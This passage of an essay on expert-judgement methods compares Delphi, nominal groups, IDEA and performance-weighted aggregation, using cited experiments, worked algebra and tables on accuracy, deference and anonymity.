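Rowe and Wright report that panelists' opinions generally converge over successive rounds. Accuracy doesn't always improve as opinions converge, however. Erffmeyer and colleagues found that the quality of estimates improved up to the fourth round and no further. In Brockhoff's study, accuracy improved up to the third round and then declined, though he tested only one group of each size.

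Convergence can still be useful if it meets Bolger and Wright's condition that those furthest from the truth move most. A little algebra shows why. Suppose the panel's mean is M, and a panelist whose estimate is x moves a fraction w of the way towards M. Her new estimate is x + w(M − x). Averaging over the panel gives

new mean = M − cov(w, x),

where cov(w, x) is the covariance between how far panelists are willing to move and how high their estimates are. The covariance is zero when everyone moves the same fraction. If people with high estimates give way more, the mean falls, and if people with low estimates give way more, it rises. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the truth lies.

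On a panel of ten, six people might say 10 percent and four might say 30 percent. The majority could then move up by 5 points, or the minority could move down by 5 points.

| | Majority's estimate | Minority's estimate | Gap | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 18% | 10% |
| Majority moves | 15% | 30% | 15 points | 21% | 15% |
| Minority moves | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 16% | 10% |

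The gap between the majority and the minority can narrow by the same amount whichever side moves. If the minority had the better evidence, the panel learns from it when the majority moves and loses information when the minority does, but a facilitator who reports only the remaining disagreement would describe both cases identically. Using the median keeps the minority's retreat from changing the group's answer, although the panel will still look more united than it was.

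Improved accuracy does not prove that panelists learned from the evidence. If the majority is usually right, following it blindly will usually make panelists more accurate. The best test of Sackman's charge uses feedback that contains no information about the right answer.

The 2023 experiment comes close to such a test, because participants always saw a majority against them, whether they were right or wrong. On eight of the ten questions, most participants had started with the right answer, and on the other two they were evenly split. If participants had been responding only to suggestion, those who were right and those who were wrong should have switched at the same rate. More people would then have abandoned a right answer than a wrong one, because more had started with a right answer.

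Bolger and colleagues found instead roughly as many changes for the better as for the worse. If 65 of every 100 first answers were right and five changed in each direction, about 14 percent of the wrong answers would have changed, compared with about 8 percent of the right ones. The rates depend on these assumed figures, but the higher rate among wrong answers suggests that participants were not just following the majority. They may have found the rationales for the right answer more convincing, or known enough to doubt a wrong first answer.

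Sackman's charge therefore seems too strong as a general description of Delphi, though it may fit panels that receive averages without reasons or face a tricky question. The football study supports him because forecasters followed wrong majorities as well as right ones. The 1996 experiment supports the reply to him because panelists who received reasons made fewer changes but better ones. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changing one's mind after a group exchange is most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and minority opinions have some protection.

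Sackman also objected that Delphi estimates remain suspect unless someone can check them against independent outcomes. Researchers could check predictions of football matches and other short-range forecasts this way. When a panel estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe, nobody can tell in time which panelists are furthest from the truth, so the facilitator cannot know whether the panelists who changed their estimates were the ones who should have.

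## Does discussion before a private estimate bring dominance back?

If one-line written reasons contain too little information to improve anyone's estimate, the obvious remedy is to let panelists talk, so they can ask what a colleague meant and get an answer at once. The nominal group technique and IDEA both allow this before panelists give their final estimates in private. In a nominal group, and in IDEA whenever the discussion is spoken, panelists know by then who argued for what, so the privacy of the final estimate is the main protection against deference.

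### What a private estimate can undo

A private final estimate lets panelists disagree safely, even with a senior colleague whose estimate they have already heard. It cannot undo deference, or commitment to a number, that developed during the discussion.

Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, reported that even slight negativity could significantly influence the final vote in a nominal group. A dismissive comment from a respected panelist during the discussion might therefore affect how the others vote later.

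Discussion may still be worth having if it corrects a mistake that the panelists share. The earlier model of a panel of ten shows how much it would have to correct. If the panelists share a bias *b* and their individual errors have variance s², the expected squared error of their average is b² + 0.10s². Suppose a discussion makes everyone move halfway towards one leader, which raises the second term to 0.325s², but also reduces the shared bias from *b* to *c*. The discussion improves the estimate only if

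b² − c² > 0.225s².

When *b* equals *s*, the discussion has to remove only about 12 percent of the bias to make up for the deference, but when *b* is half of *s*, it has to remove about 68 percent. When *b* is less than about 0.47*s*, even removing all of the bias would not be enough. Mild deference is much easier to offset. If panelists move a tenth of the way towards the leader and *b* is half of *s*, removing about 2 percent of the bias is enough.

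Discussion should therefore help most when a panel shares a misunderstanding that one member can clear up, and do most harm when the panelists' errors are unrelated and would have cancelled out anyway. These thresholds are optimistic about discussion because the model leaves out the possibility that it spreads a new bias.

### Two early experiments with nominal groups

In 1973 Gustafson, Shukla, Delbecq and Walster compared people working alone with ordinary interacting groups, Delphi groups and nominal groups. Participants estimated how likely it was that a person of a given height or weight was male or female. These problems had correct answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. Boje and Murnighan (1978) adapted two of the problems in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*. In one, the average man weighs 154 pounds and the average woman 128, and participants estimate how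 many of 100 people weighing 150 pounds are men. The correct answer is about 81.

The nominal groups were more accurate than both the interacting groups and the Delphi groups. According to Rowe and Wright, the Delphi groups were less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items, and less accurate than separate statistical groups on six of eight. If feedback had made no difference, the first result would occur about 4 percent of the time and the second about 14 percent. These percentages are correct only if the items are independent, which is doubtful because the same groups answered all of them using much the same reasoning.

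The experiment is an imperfect test of anonymity. Boje and Murnighan describe the participants as face to face but not interacting, so people in the Delphi groups could apparently see who else was taking part. They also describe the feedback only as the other members' responses. If the feedback contained no reasons, the nominal groups may have done better because they exchanged arguments, and a Delphi panel with written rationales might have done just as well.

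The second experiment, by Van de Ven and Delbecq in 1974, measured ideas and satisfaction instead of accuracy. Boje and Murnighan describe what is evidently the same study, in which groups wrote a job description for dormitory counsellors. The Delphi groups produced much richer descriptions than the interacting groups and suggested about as many solutions as the nominal groups. Graefe and Armstrong add that members of the nominal groups were the most satisfied with the process, while satisfaction differed little between Delphi and ordinary meetings.

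Rowe and Wright list this experiment alongside Gustafson's as one in which nominal groups made more accurate judgments than Delphi groups. Strictly speaking, only Gustafson's experiment supports that claim, because there is no correct job description for a dormitory counsellor against which to measure accuracy.

Satisfaction still matters to an organiser because, as Graefe and Armstrong point out, people who dislike a process may reject an accurate result. But they found no evidence that satisfied groups perform better. In their experiment, the Delphi panelists reported the most disagreement within the group but also the most confidence in its answers.

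### Nominal groups against Delphi

Rowe and Wright count six comparisons of the two techniques: the two early experiments and studies by Miner, by Fischer, by Boje and Murnighan, and by Erffmeyer and Lane.

| Study | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gustafson and colleagues, 1973 | Accuracy of probability estimates | Nominal groups better |
| Van de Ven and Delbecq, 1974 | Ideas and satisfaction | Nominal groups better |
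| Miner, 1979 | Quality of the answer, multiplied by how acceptable members found it | No clear difference |
| Fischer, 1981 | Accuracy of probability forecasts | No clear difference |
| Boje and Murnighan, 1982 | Accuracy of probability and almanac estimates | No clear difference |
| Erffmeyer and Lane, 1984 | Quality of judgments | Delphi better |

When the job-description results are excluded, each technique did better in one study, and the other three studies show no clear difference. In Graefe and Armstrong's later experiment, the techniques also performed nearly equally well.

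Rowe and Wright had thought nominal groups might do better, because people can explore a disagreement more deeply by talking. But they saw no compelling evidence that nominal groups were more accurate, and preferred Delphi because it is cheaper and easier to run. They suggest that discussion may also give too much weight to the most vocal or eloquent panelists, which would offset its benefit. This remains a guess, because none of the results they cite show who influenced whom.

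The results in Boje and Murnighan's 1978 working paper, which apparently describes the same experiment as their 1982 article, are less neutral than the table suggests. The nominal groups had significantly larger absolute errors than both the Delphi groups and the averaged estimates of people who worked alone.

The design comes unusually close to comparing named with anonymous feedback. Students in both kinds of group made three estimates for each problem and gave a fact or reason to support them, and the mean was the group's answer. In the Delphi groups, the students sat behind opaque partitions while the experimenter and two assistants copied every estimate and reason word for word and handed them round. In the nominal groups, the experimenter introduced the students to each other and seated them around a table. The students read out their estimates while the experimenter wrote them on a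 blackboard, and then had a brief discussion. They wrote each new estimate individually but then presented it to the group in turn, so their answers were less private than in a standard nominal group.

It would be natural to conclude that talking under one's own name made the estimates worse. The average answers point to another explanation:

| Problem | Correct answer | Nominal groups, first to third estimate | Delphi groups, first to third estimate |
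|---|---|---|---|
| Men among 100 people weighing 150 pounds | 81 | 74 to 74 | 74 to 79 |
| Men among 100 people 5 feet 8 inches tall | 64 | 71 to 77 | 65 to 72 |
| Diameter of Jupiter, in miles | 86,800 | 154,000 to 198,600 | 95,990 to 173,100 |
| Dollar bills in a pound | 490 | 949 to 984 | 653 to 816 |

On the last three problems, the nominal groups were much further from the truth than the Delphi groups before anyone had spoken. Both then moved further away, the Delphi groups by at least as much as the nominal groups. On the remaining problem, both started equally far from the truth, and the Delphi groups improved more.

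These averages can hide errors that cancel out between groups. However, Boje and Murnighan also found that the differences in absolute error between the techniques did not change significantly over the three rounds, so discussion is unlikely to explain most of the nominal groups' disadvantage. With 19 groups for each technique, the nominal groups may have started with worse guessers by chance. Students who sat around a table might also have made different first estimates because they expected to read them out, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

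In both kinds of group, some students tried to influence the others by appealing to status, claiming relevant expertise such as having taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank. Anonymity did not keep these claims out of the Delphi groups, because the assistants copied the reasons word for word. A facilitator who condensed the reasons could have removed the claims, but some may have been useful. Someone who has handled money in a bank may well know more than the others about the weight of a dollar bill.

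Confidence grew by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale in both the nominal and the Delphi groups, compared with 0.4 among people who worked alone. The nominal groups rated their method highest for effectiveness, satisfaction and freedom to contribute, despite making the largest errors.

The comparisons suggest that panels lose little accuracy on average when members discuss a question openly and then answer individually. If hiding who makes each argument greatly improved estimates, Delphi should have outperformed the nominal groups more often. But the groups were small and few, and many of the participants were students with no superiors in the room. Dominance could also have done some harm in the nominal groups while the exchange of information offset it, in which case a comparison of average errors would not show either effect.

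Graefe and Armstrong's experiment offers a way to separate persuasion from agreement without conviction. Their nominal groups recorded a joint answer to each question before the members moved to separate tables and wrote their final estimates. If many of these estimates differed from the joint answer, the discussion had produced agreement without conviction, and the private estimates recovered some of the dissent. If hardly any differed, either the discussion had persuaded the members or the private estimate came too late to help. Comparing both sets of answers with the truth would show whether the final step improved accuracy.

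### Forecasting world events with IDEA

IDEA keeps the nominal group's order of estimate, discussion and second estimate, but its first estimates appear under codenames. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, tested it on forecasts of geopolitical events. They compared it with a prediction market and a simple average of people's probabilities (an equally weighted linear pool).

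They concluded that IDEA performed well relative to both. Some results were not statistically significant, and they thought the study might have been too small to detect important effects. In their view, discussion improved the forecasts by clarifying the questions and letting people share and debate what they knew. They presented their conclusions as conjectures for others to investigate.

We can learn little about dominance from a good result against these two rivals, because neither gives people much chance to defer to a named colleague. If IDEA did better, discussion and a second estimate must have done more good than harm, but dominance could still have been part of the harm.

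Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, analysed four years of forecasts from the US intelligence tournament in which IDEA's developers refined the method. The 150 people who answered at least one question in both rounds ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts and worked in groups of about ten. Nobody answered more than 96 of the 155 questions. The questions were about events that would usually be settled within a year, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by April 2013.

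The groups worked remotely, first by email and later through a website with a board where participants could comment, share links and rate the information others had posted.

Most participants had a better average Brier score after the discussion than before it, so those who changed their minds tended to move towards what eventually happened. They also became more confident, giving narrower intervals. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group that answered twice without a discussion, so some or all of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

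Participants who commented more, shared more resources or viewed more of them had better scores. Hanea and colleagues take this as evidence that discussion is valuable, but diligent forecasters probably read more, write more and forecast better whether or not they learn anything from the group.

The people who wrote the most comments on this website tended to be the better forecasters, so a group that gave them extra weight may have gained from it. Dalkey, by contrast, had argued that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. The website pattern may not hold for spoken discussion, because writing comments takes more preparation than talking at length in a meeting.

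The facilitator can also give better forecasters more weight without anyone on the panel deferring to them. In 2013–14, Hanea and colleagues weighted answers by measured performance within a group of the previous year's best performers, who did not know their group was special. This gave a slightly better Brier score than simple averaging, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them.

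### Would dominance have shown up in the forecasts?

Another result from the tournament is more informative about deference, although Hanea and colleagues used it to address critics' worry that discussion makes people's answers too dependent on one another. They checked the average correlation between the answers of people in the same group, allowing for whether each event occurred. It was effectively the same before and after the discussion.

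Strong deference should have raised that correlation. In the earlier model, everyone except the leader moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the leader's estimate. Any two of the others now have a share *w* of the leader's error in common, so their covariance is w²s². Each of their estimates has variance [(1 − w)² + w²]s². The correlation between them is therefore

w² / [(1 − w)² + w²],

and the correlation between the leader and any of the others is

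w / √[(1 − w)² + w²].

On a panel of ten, the effect depends heavily on how far people move:

| How far the others move | Correlation between two of the others | Correlation with the leader | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth of the way | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Halfway | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

Researchers could hardly miss a rise in the correlation from 0 to 0.54, but they could easily miss one from 0 to 0.03. An unchanged correlation is therefore good evidence against widespread strong deference in these groups, but almost no evidence about mild deference. In the same model, though, mild deference barely affects the accuracy of the panel's average.

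Real forecasts are more complicated than the model. Participants who read the same news start with correlated errors, which leaves less room for the correlation to rise. An average over many groups could also hide one group with a domineering member. The participants were volunteers typing to one another, mostly through a website, rather than colleagues in a room with their head of department.

### The Great Barrier Reef

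In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA on people more like the experts that organisers usually recruit. They invited 305 people with some knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef, of whom 76 completed the first round and 58 the second. The participants included ecologists, fisheries managers and biosecurity specialists. The researchers asked 14 questions about coming events on the reef, half about living things and half about physical conditions such as water temperature and wind speed. One was the starfish question that IDEA's guide uses as an example. They could score only 13 of the questions, because officials changed how they recorded turtle strandings and the remaining answer could not be checked.

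Participants were randomly divided into eight groups of nine or ten, which shrank to between five and nine as people withdrew. After the first estimates, each group received a graph of its members' anonymised answers. For ten days, participants sent comments to the facilitator, who compiled them and emailed them round each day. Participants then gave their second estimates.

To score accuracy, Hemming and colleagues rescaled the answers to each question so that the lowest estimate became 0 and the highest became 1. They then added 1 to each estimate and to the true value, took the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and averaged the absolute values over the questions, so a perfect score is 0. They measured calibration by counting how often the participants' 80 percent intervals contained the true value.

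| Measure | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of the median group | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Error of the average of all 58 participants | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Intervals containing the truth, median group | 69% | 77% |
| Intervals containing the truth, average of all 58 | 69% | 69% |

A group's first estimate is the simple average of its members' estimates before any contact. The error of that average was about a quarter lower than a typical individual's. The feedback, discussion and second estimate reduced the group's error by about another eighth. Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two less accurate. When the researchers averaged all 58 participants, the second round made almost no difference.

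Individuals benefited more clearly than groups. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical individual improved on 67 percent of the questions where they changed their best estimate, but the typical group improved on only 52 percent of the questions where its average changed. The confidence interval for groups ran from 44 to 60 percent, so a change in a group's average may have been as likely to make it worse as to make it better. Groups could still improve overall if the improvements were larger than the declines.

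Some of the improvement came from correcting errors that had little to do with expertise. One participant had entered 60 as the starfish density and corrected it to 0.6 after seeing the group's results. The facilitator also reworded two ambiguous questions before the second round. A panel can catch such errors without learning anyone's name, and perhaps without much discussion.

Large errors of this kind also affect the accuracy scores. The highest and lowest estimates set the scale, so one extreme answer pushes all the others close together on it. The scores therefore probably understate how much the other participants' answers differed on those questions.

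Hemming and colleagues found little evidence of groupthink or social influence. Participants seemed strongly attached to their first answers, and the typical participant changed only 3 of 13 best estimates and 7 of 13 intervals. A dominant participant can have little influence on people who rarely change their estimates. But the researchers did not report whether the changes were towards particular participants' estimates.

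The discussion was also closer to Delphi than to a nominal group. Participants chose code names, saw anonymised estimates and communicated through a facilitator instead of talking to one another. Only 31 people attended the opening teleconference. If little dominance occurred, that may be because participants seldom knew whose views they were reading, not because they gave their second estimates privately.

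### What the IDEA studies tested and what they assumed

The tournament and the reef study both tested feedback, discussion and a second estimate together. The estimates improved, by a modest amount where the researchers measured the size of the change. Neither study had a control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so neither can show how much each part contributed.

The method relies on the assumption that a private second estimate limits dominance. Hanea and colleagues accept that people in a spoken discussion often have to reveal which estimate is theirs, and that this exposes them to dominant individuals, pressure to conform and halo effects, where a generally good impression of someone makes their answer seem better. They also note that people may stay silent about their estimate to avoid identifying themselves. They argue that a strictly anonymous second estimate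 "largely mitigates" these problems. The argument is plausible for pressure to conform, but weaker for halo effects, because someone who admires a colleague's judgment can still be swayed by it when estimating in private.

Testing this assumption would take two experiments. In the first, all the panels would hold the same kind of named discussion, but half would read out their second estimates and half would submit them privately. This would show the effect of keeping the estimates private. In the second, everyone would answer privately, but half the panels would discuss the question under their own names and half under codenames. This would show whether named discussion brings dominance back even when the estimates are private. None of the three IDEA studies made either comparison.

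Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, knew each other only by their online identifiers, and Hanea and colleagues report that structured discussion improved their performance. Discussion can evidently work without real names, though an equally good discussion with names might have worked as well. Hanea and colleagues leave open whether their own findings would hold among people who want status or would rather withhold information, and many expert panels include both kinds of people.

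Avoiding discussion altogether also causes problems. Hanea and colleagues cite a plant-health exercise that tried to use Delphi to elicit probability distributions and ran into long delays and other difficulties. Without direct contact, the experts found it harder to clarify their reasoning, their assumptions and the details of the questionnaire.

Some protocols drop the private final estimate. In the Sheffield elicitation framework, experts discuss their differences and try to agree on a single group judgment. Hanea and colleagues object that in such consensus-seeking protocols, the panelists in effect decide during the discussion how much weight each person's judgment gets. They argue that this makes the result harder to verify or reproduce and leaves it open to groupthink and overconfidence.

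Researchers may be able to look for dominance without running a new experiment, since an IDEA facilitator already has every panelist's first and second estimates. Let x be a panelist's first estimate, M the group's first average and L the first estimate of a senior colleague. The panelist's change can then be modelled as

change = α(M − x) + β(L − x),

where α measures movement towards the group as a whole and β any additional movement towards the senior colleague. Suppose a panelist starts at 10 percent when the group's average is 20 and the senior colleague's estimate is 40. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, she moves up by 5 points because of the group and 3 because of the colleague, and finishes at 18.

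An analyst cannot separate the two from one panelist's change, because many combinations of α and β would produce the same 8 points. The analyst would need many panelists and questions, and would have to calculate β for junior colleagues too, in case people move towards anyone who makes an argument. A higher β for senior colleagues would still not prove undue deference, since they may have had the better arguments. Panelists moving towards senior colleagues as readily when those colleagues were wrong as when they were right would suggest undue deference.

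## What does a panel lose by hiding names?

A panel that hides names discards useful evidence if senior panelists are usually more accurate, because the others would then be right to move towards their estimates. It may also lose some of the trust and care that come with signed work.

### Does reputation predict accuracy?

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride et al., 2011) compared experts' reputations with their accuracy at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 experts worked in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology, and ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience.

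Participants first told each other about their training and experience. They then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do on test questions about the workshop's subject. The average rating from a participant's peers measured their status. Everyone then answered five to ten factual questions. After seeing the group's estimates and, in most cases, discussing them, they answered again in private, much as in IDEA.

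The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings correlated with peer ratings at 0.68 to 0.94, even though in some workshops most people were strangers who had heard only a brief introduction. Peer ratings also correlated with years of experience, at 0.49 to 0.84.

Status was a much weaker predictor of accuracy. The researchers measured error, so a negative correlation in the table means higher-status participants were more accurate.

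| Workshop | Participants | Status and error, first estimate | Status and error, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

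None of these correlations was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that accurate experts can be identified only by testing them. But the workshops were small, and with 20 participants a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, and their average, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.19 in each round. If status and accuracy were unrelated, an average that far from zero would arise about 6 percent of the time.

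High-status participants may therefore have been slightly more accurate, though a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the differences in accuracy between people. The true relationship could be stronger, because luck has a large effect on scores from only five to ten questions. Roger Cooke, who devised a widely used method of weighting experts, wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting "does not correlate with citations, status, or blue ribbons", but the results of the six workshops don't quite support such an absolute claim.

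Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average was usually at least as accurate as the best-regarded participant. That comparison favours the average, because they used that participant's estimates from before the discussion and the group's from after it.

Other studies have found little benefit from conventional credentials. In an elicitation about the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues saw no clear difference in first-round performance by title, age, employer or previous experience advising on the reef. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than those who hadn't, by the equivalent of about two questions out of 13. But the researchers compared several characteristics, so one could easily have stood out by chance.

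Specialist knowledge did not help the forecasters in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* either. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.61 on the studies for which the investigators had identified them as experts and 0.52 on the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also more optimistic about their own area, where 63 percent of their forecasts gave a replication at least a 75 percent chance of success, compared with 51 percent elsewhere.

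### When would deference be justified?

In the earlier model of a panel of ten, when the other members moved their estimates even a tenth of the way towards a leader's, the panel's average became more accurate only if the leader's typical error was below about 81 percent of a colleague's.

Reputation alone probably won't identify anyone that good. Suppose the standard deviation of the panelists' typical errors is 30 percent of their average. If status and accuracy are related as weakly as in the workshops, the most eminent of the ten should have an error about 9 percent smaller than average. If the true correlation were 0.4 and the workshops understated it by chance, the figure would be about 18 percent, still not quite enough to justify even that small a move.

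Deferring to a colleague makes more sense when a panelist has better evidence of the colleague's accuracy than reputation. Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters learn from quick, clear feedback on predictions made under their own names. A forecaster with a long record of such predictions has earned some deference on tomorrow's rain. So has a panelist who ran the only survey of the reef under discussion, at least on questions about that survey. In both cases, the facilitator can often share the useful information, the record or the survey, without the name.

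Self-rated expertise is another possible guide to accuracy, but the evidence conflicts. In a research proposal from the early 1970s, RAND credited large gains in accuracy to selecting the panelists who rated themselves most competent. In the workshops, self-ratings followed peer ratings so closely that they were probably not a much better guide.

The difference may come from what people were rating. In the Delphi procedure that Brown described, panelists rated their competence on each question, whereas the workshop participants rated how well they would do overall. A panelist may know that she has read about African telephones and not about the Marines, even if she can't tell whether she estimates better than her neighbour. The cancer forecasts are a reason for caution, though, because people who were more familiar with a subject were more optimistic but did not score better.

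If organisers use self-ratings, they needn't show them to the panel, since members could treat them as a sign of status. The facilitator can collect the ratings privately and check whether the people who claim the most knowledge of a question answer it differently from the rest.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Cooke's classical model uses test questions instead of reputation to decide how much weight each expert receives in the final estimate. Experts answer these along with the client's questions, and those who do well on the test receive more weight. The facilitator knows the true answers to the test questions or will soon learn them. The facilitator also needs to know which answers came from the same person, but the other panelists don't, so the method works with codenames.

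Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain the scoring. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three numbers:

- a low value, which she thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below
- a middle value, which the truth is equally likely to fall above or below
- a high value, which she thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of exceeding

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, the truth should fall in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. The facilitator compares these expected shares, *p*, with the shares that actually occurred, *s*, by calculating

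2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where M is the number of test questions. The result is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The facilitator then converts it into a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each answer ten test questions. The true answers fall in Anna's four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives her a calibration score of 0.83. They fall in Ben's four ranges 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, which gives him a score of about 0.002. His score is so low because six of the ten true answers lie outside intervals that he thought would contain 90 percent of them.

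Calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score. This score is higher when an expert concentrates her probability in a narrow range. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score. Even if Ben's intervals are narrow enough to give him twice Anna's information score, she still receives more than 99 percent of the weight. Facilitators often set a minimum calibration score, such as 0.05, below which an expert gets no weight.

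One or two people can therefore determine almost the whole estimate. This resembles the dominance that anonymity was supposed to prevent, but the weights come from a rule everyone accepted beforehand and from performance others can check. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that zero weights make some analysts nervous. They reply that other experts have usually contributed the same knowledge, and that every expert's answers still help set the range of possible values.

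The calibration score can also rank a more accurate expert lower. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with identical answers to ten questions, except that one got the middle value exactly right four times. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the method counts an exact match as falling in the range below the middle value. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences of this size.

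A more serious limitation for some panels is that the classical model rewards experts for stating their uncertainty honestly rather than for making a good best guess. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) reports almost no linear correlation between experts' calibration scores and the percentage error of their middle values, and only a weak rank correlation. A client who wants a single number may therefore give the most weight to experts whose best guesses are not the most accurate.

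### How well do performance weights work?

Testing experts can be worthwhile because many are poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane found that 73 percent of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Combining experts' estimates helped a great deal. In 74 studies, fewer than 7 percent of the combined estimates scored below 0.05, whether they were weighted equally or by performance.

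Hanea and Nane then compared the two kinds of weighting in the 63 studies with at least ten test questions. Performance weights gave clearly better calibration in 51 percent of the studies, about the same in 41 percent and worse in 8 percent. They also nearly always gave narrower distributions.

The most recent analysis, *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025), compares five ways of measuring calibration across 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights on four of the five. The exception was a measure that can't distinguish an expert who always guesses too low from one who errs equally in both directions.

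A method will look good if researchers score it on the same questions they used to set the weights, so it is fairer to score it on different ones. Rongen and colleagues, who include Cooke, report that in earlier tests of this fairer kind, performance weights made the combined estimates more informative without making them less well calibrated. The main benefit on new questions is therefore a narrower range that is about as trustworthy as the wider one produced without performance weights.

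Hemming, Hanea and colleagues found a similar result in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* when they applied the classical model to the reef experiment's second-round answers. The typical group's calibration score was 0.36 both with equal weights and with most versions of the performance weights. Its information score rose from 1.14 to at least 1.56 with the versions that chose the best-scoring combination of experts. But these versions made some groups' best guesses less accurate than the typical individual's.

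For best guesses, a panel may get most of the benefit of performance weights without any test questions by combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the middle of the result. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) found that this improved on the equally weighted combination of experts' middle values by 46 percent. Performance weights raised the improvement to 65 percent, so equal weights achieved about 70 percent of the gain.

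Performance weights work only if some experts are more skilled than others, not just luckier. Nane and Cooke tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel about a thousand times to create imaginary experts, each with a random mix of the real experts' answers. If the real experts were equally skilled, the best of them should have done no better than the best imaginary ones. Across the 49 studies, the best real experts did better in both calibration and the accuracy of their best guesses. Experts do differ in skill, although their colleagues can't easily tell who is more skilled.

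But panels also make errors that no choice of weights can remove. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Nane and Cooke recorded where the truth fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55 percent of the variation, and differences between experts less than 2 percent. This shows that the experts tended to err in the same direction. On one question, the truth lay on average at about the 94th percentile of their distributions, so nearly all of them had guessed too low. The experts may still have differed in skill, because someone who is far too high on half the questions and far too low on the rest has the same average percentile as someone who is well calibrated.

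Performance weights also depend on suitable test questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, ideally on the same subject as the real questions and with answers that become known soon after the exercise. Questions on a related subject are less desirable because researchers don't yet know how well an expert's skill carries over. The standard method is for quantities such as costs or temperatures. There is also a version for the probabilities of events, but it needs many more test questions and few people have used it.

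### Credibility and context

Names may also affect how seriously panelists take each other's written reasons. The loss from hiding them depends on whether the other panelists can check the reason. They can check an anonymous panelist's point that a calculation counts the same risk twice. But if she writes that a safety valve fails more often than the official figures suggest, they need to know how she knows. The claim is much more credible coming from an engineer who maintains the valve than from someone who heard it at a conference.

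Panelists who can't tell an engineer's observation from a rumour may ignore the engineer or believe the rumour. Unsigned comments can still change people's minds, as they did in the inkblot experiment, and McLeod's anonymous groups worked harder to persuade. That effort might produce better arguments, but it can't easily replace evidence whose value depends on who observed it.

A name can also help readers spot a conflict of interest. A low estimate of a drug's risks deserves a second look if the panelist works for the manufacturer, but when panelists use codenames, only the facilitator can make that connection.

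The facilitator can restore some of the context lost by hiding names, for example by adding "has maintained these valves since 2015" or "employed by a manufacturer" to a comment after checking that it is true. The label should describe how the panelist got the evidence, or what interest she has in the answer, and leave out her rank. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, a short account of someone's career created strong expectations that predicted little about accuracy. Labelling a comment "professor, 200 publications" would probably create the same expectations, even without a name.

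Even a label with little detail can identify someone in a small field. If only one panelist has ever maintained the valve, it may be better for the facilitator to verify the claim privately and report that a panelist with direct experience has confirmed it.

### Effort and care

People may take less care over an answer that nobody will connect with them. Sackman complained that Delphi panelists gave snap judgments and could go through a whole study without justifying any of them. But those panelists might have hurried under their own names too, so this is weak evidence against anonymity. Postmes and Lea combined experiments on group decision support systems and found that anonymous groups wrote slightly more comments than named ones, although more comments need not mean more thought.

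The classical model gives panelists a reason to answer carefully without exposing them to their colleagues. Its scoring aims to reward experts for stating what they really believe, but panelists who can recognize the test questions may have that incentive only on those. Hanea and Nane describe questionnaires that mix test questions with the real ones, and suggest that test questions about future events may not stand out. Panelists who can't tell which answers will affect their weight have a reason to be careful with all of them.

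### Sackman's case for accountability

Sackman's larger objection was to what he called "circular buck-passing", in which anonymity lets everyone avoid responsibility for the result. The director can present the result as the product of an objective procedure, a panelist can blame the others for any finding she dislikes, and the client can deny any part in it.

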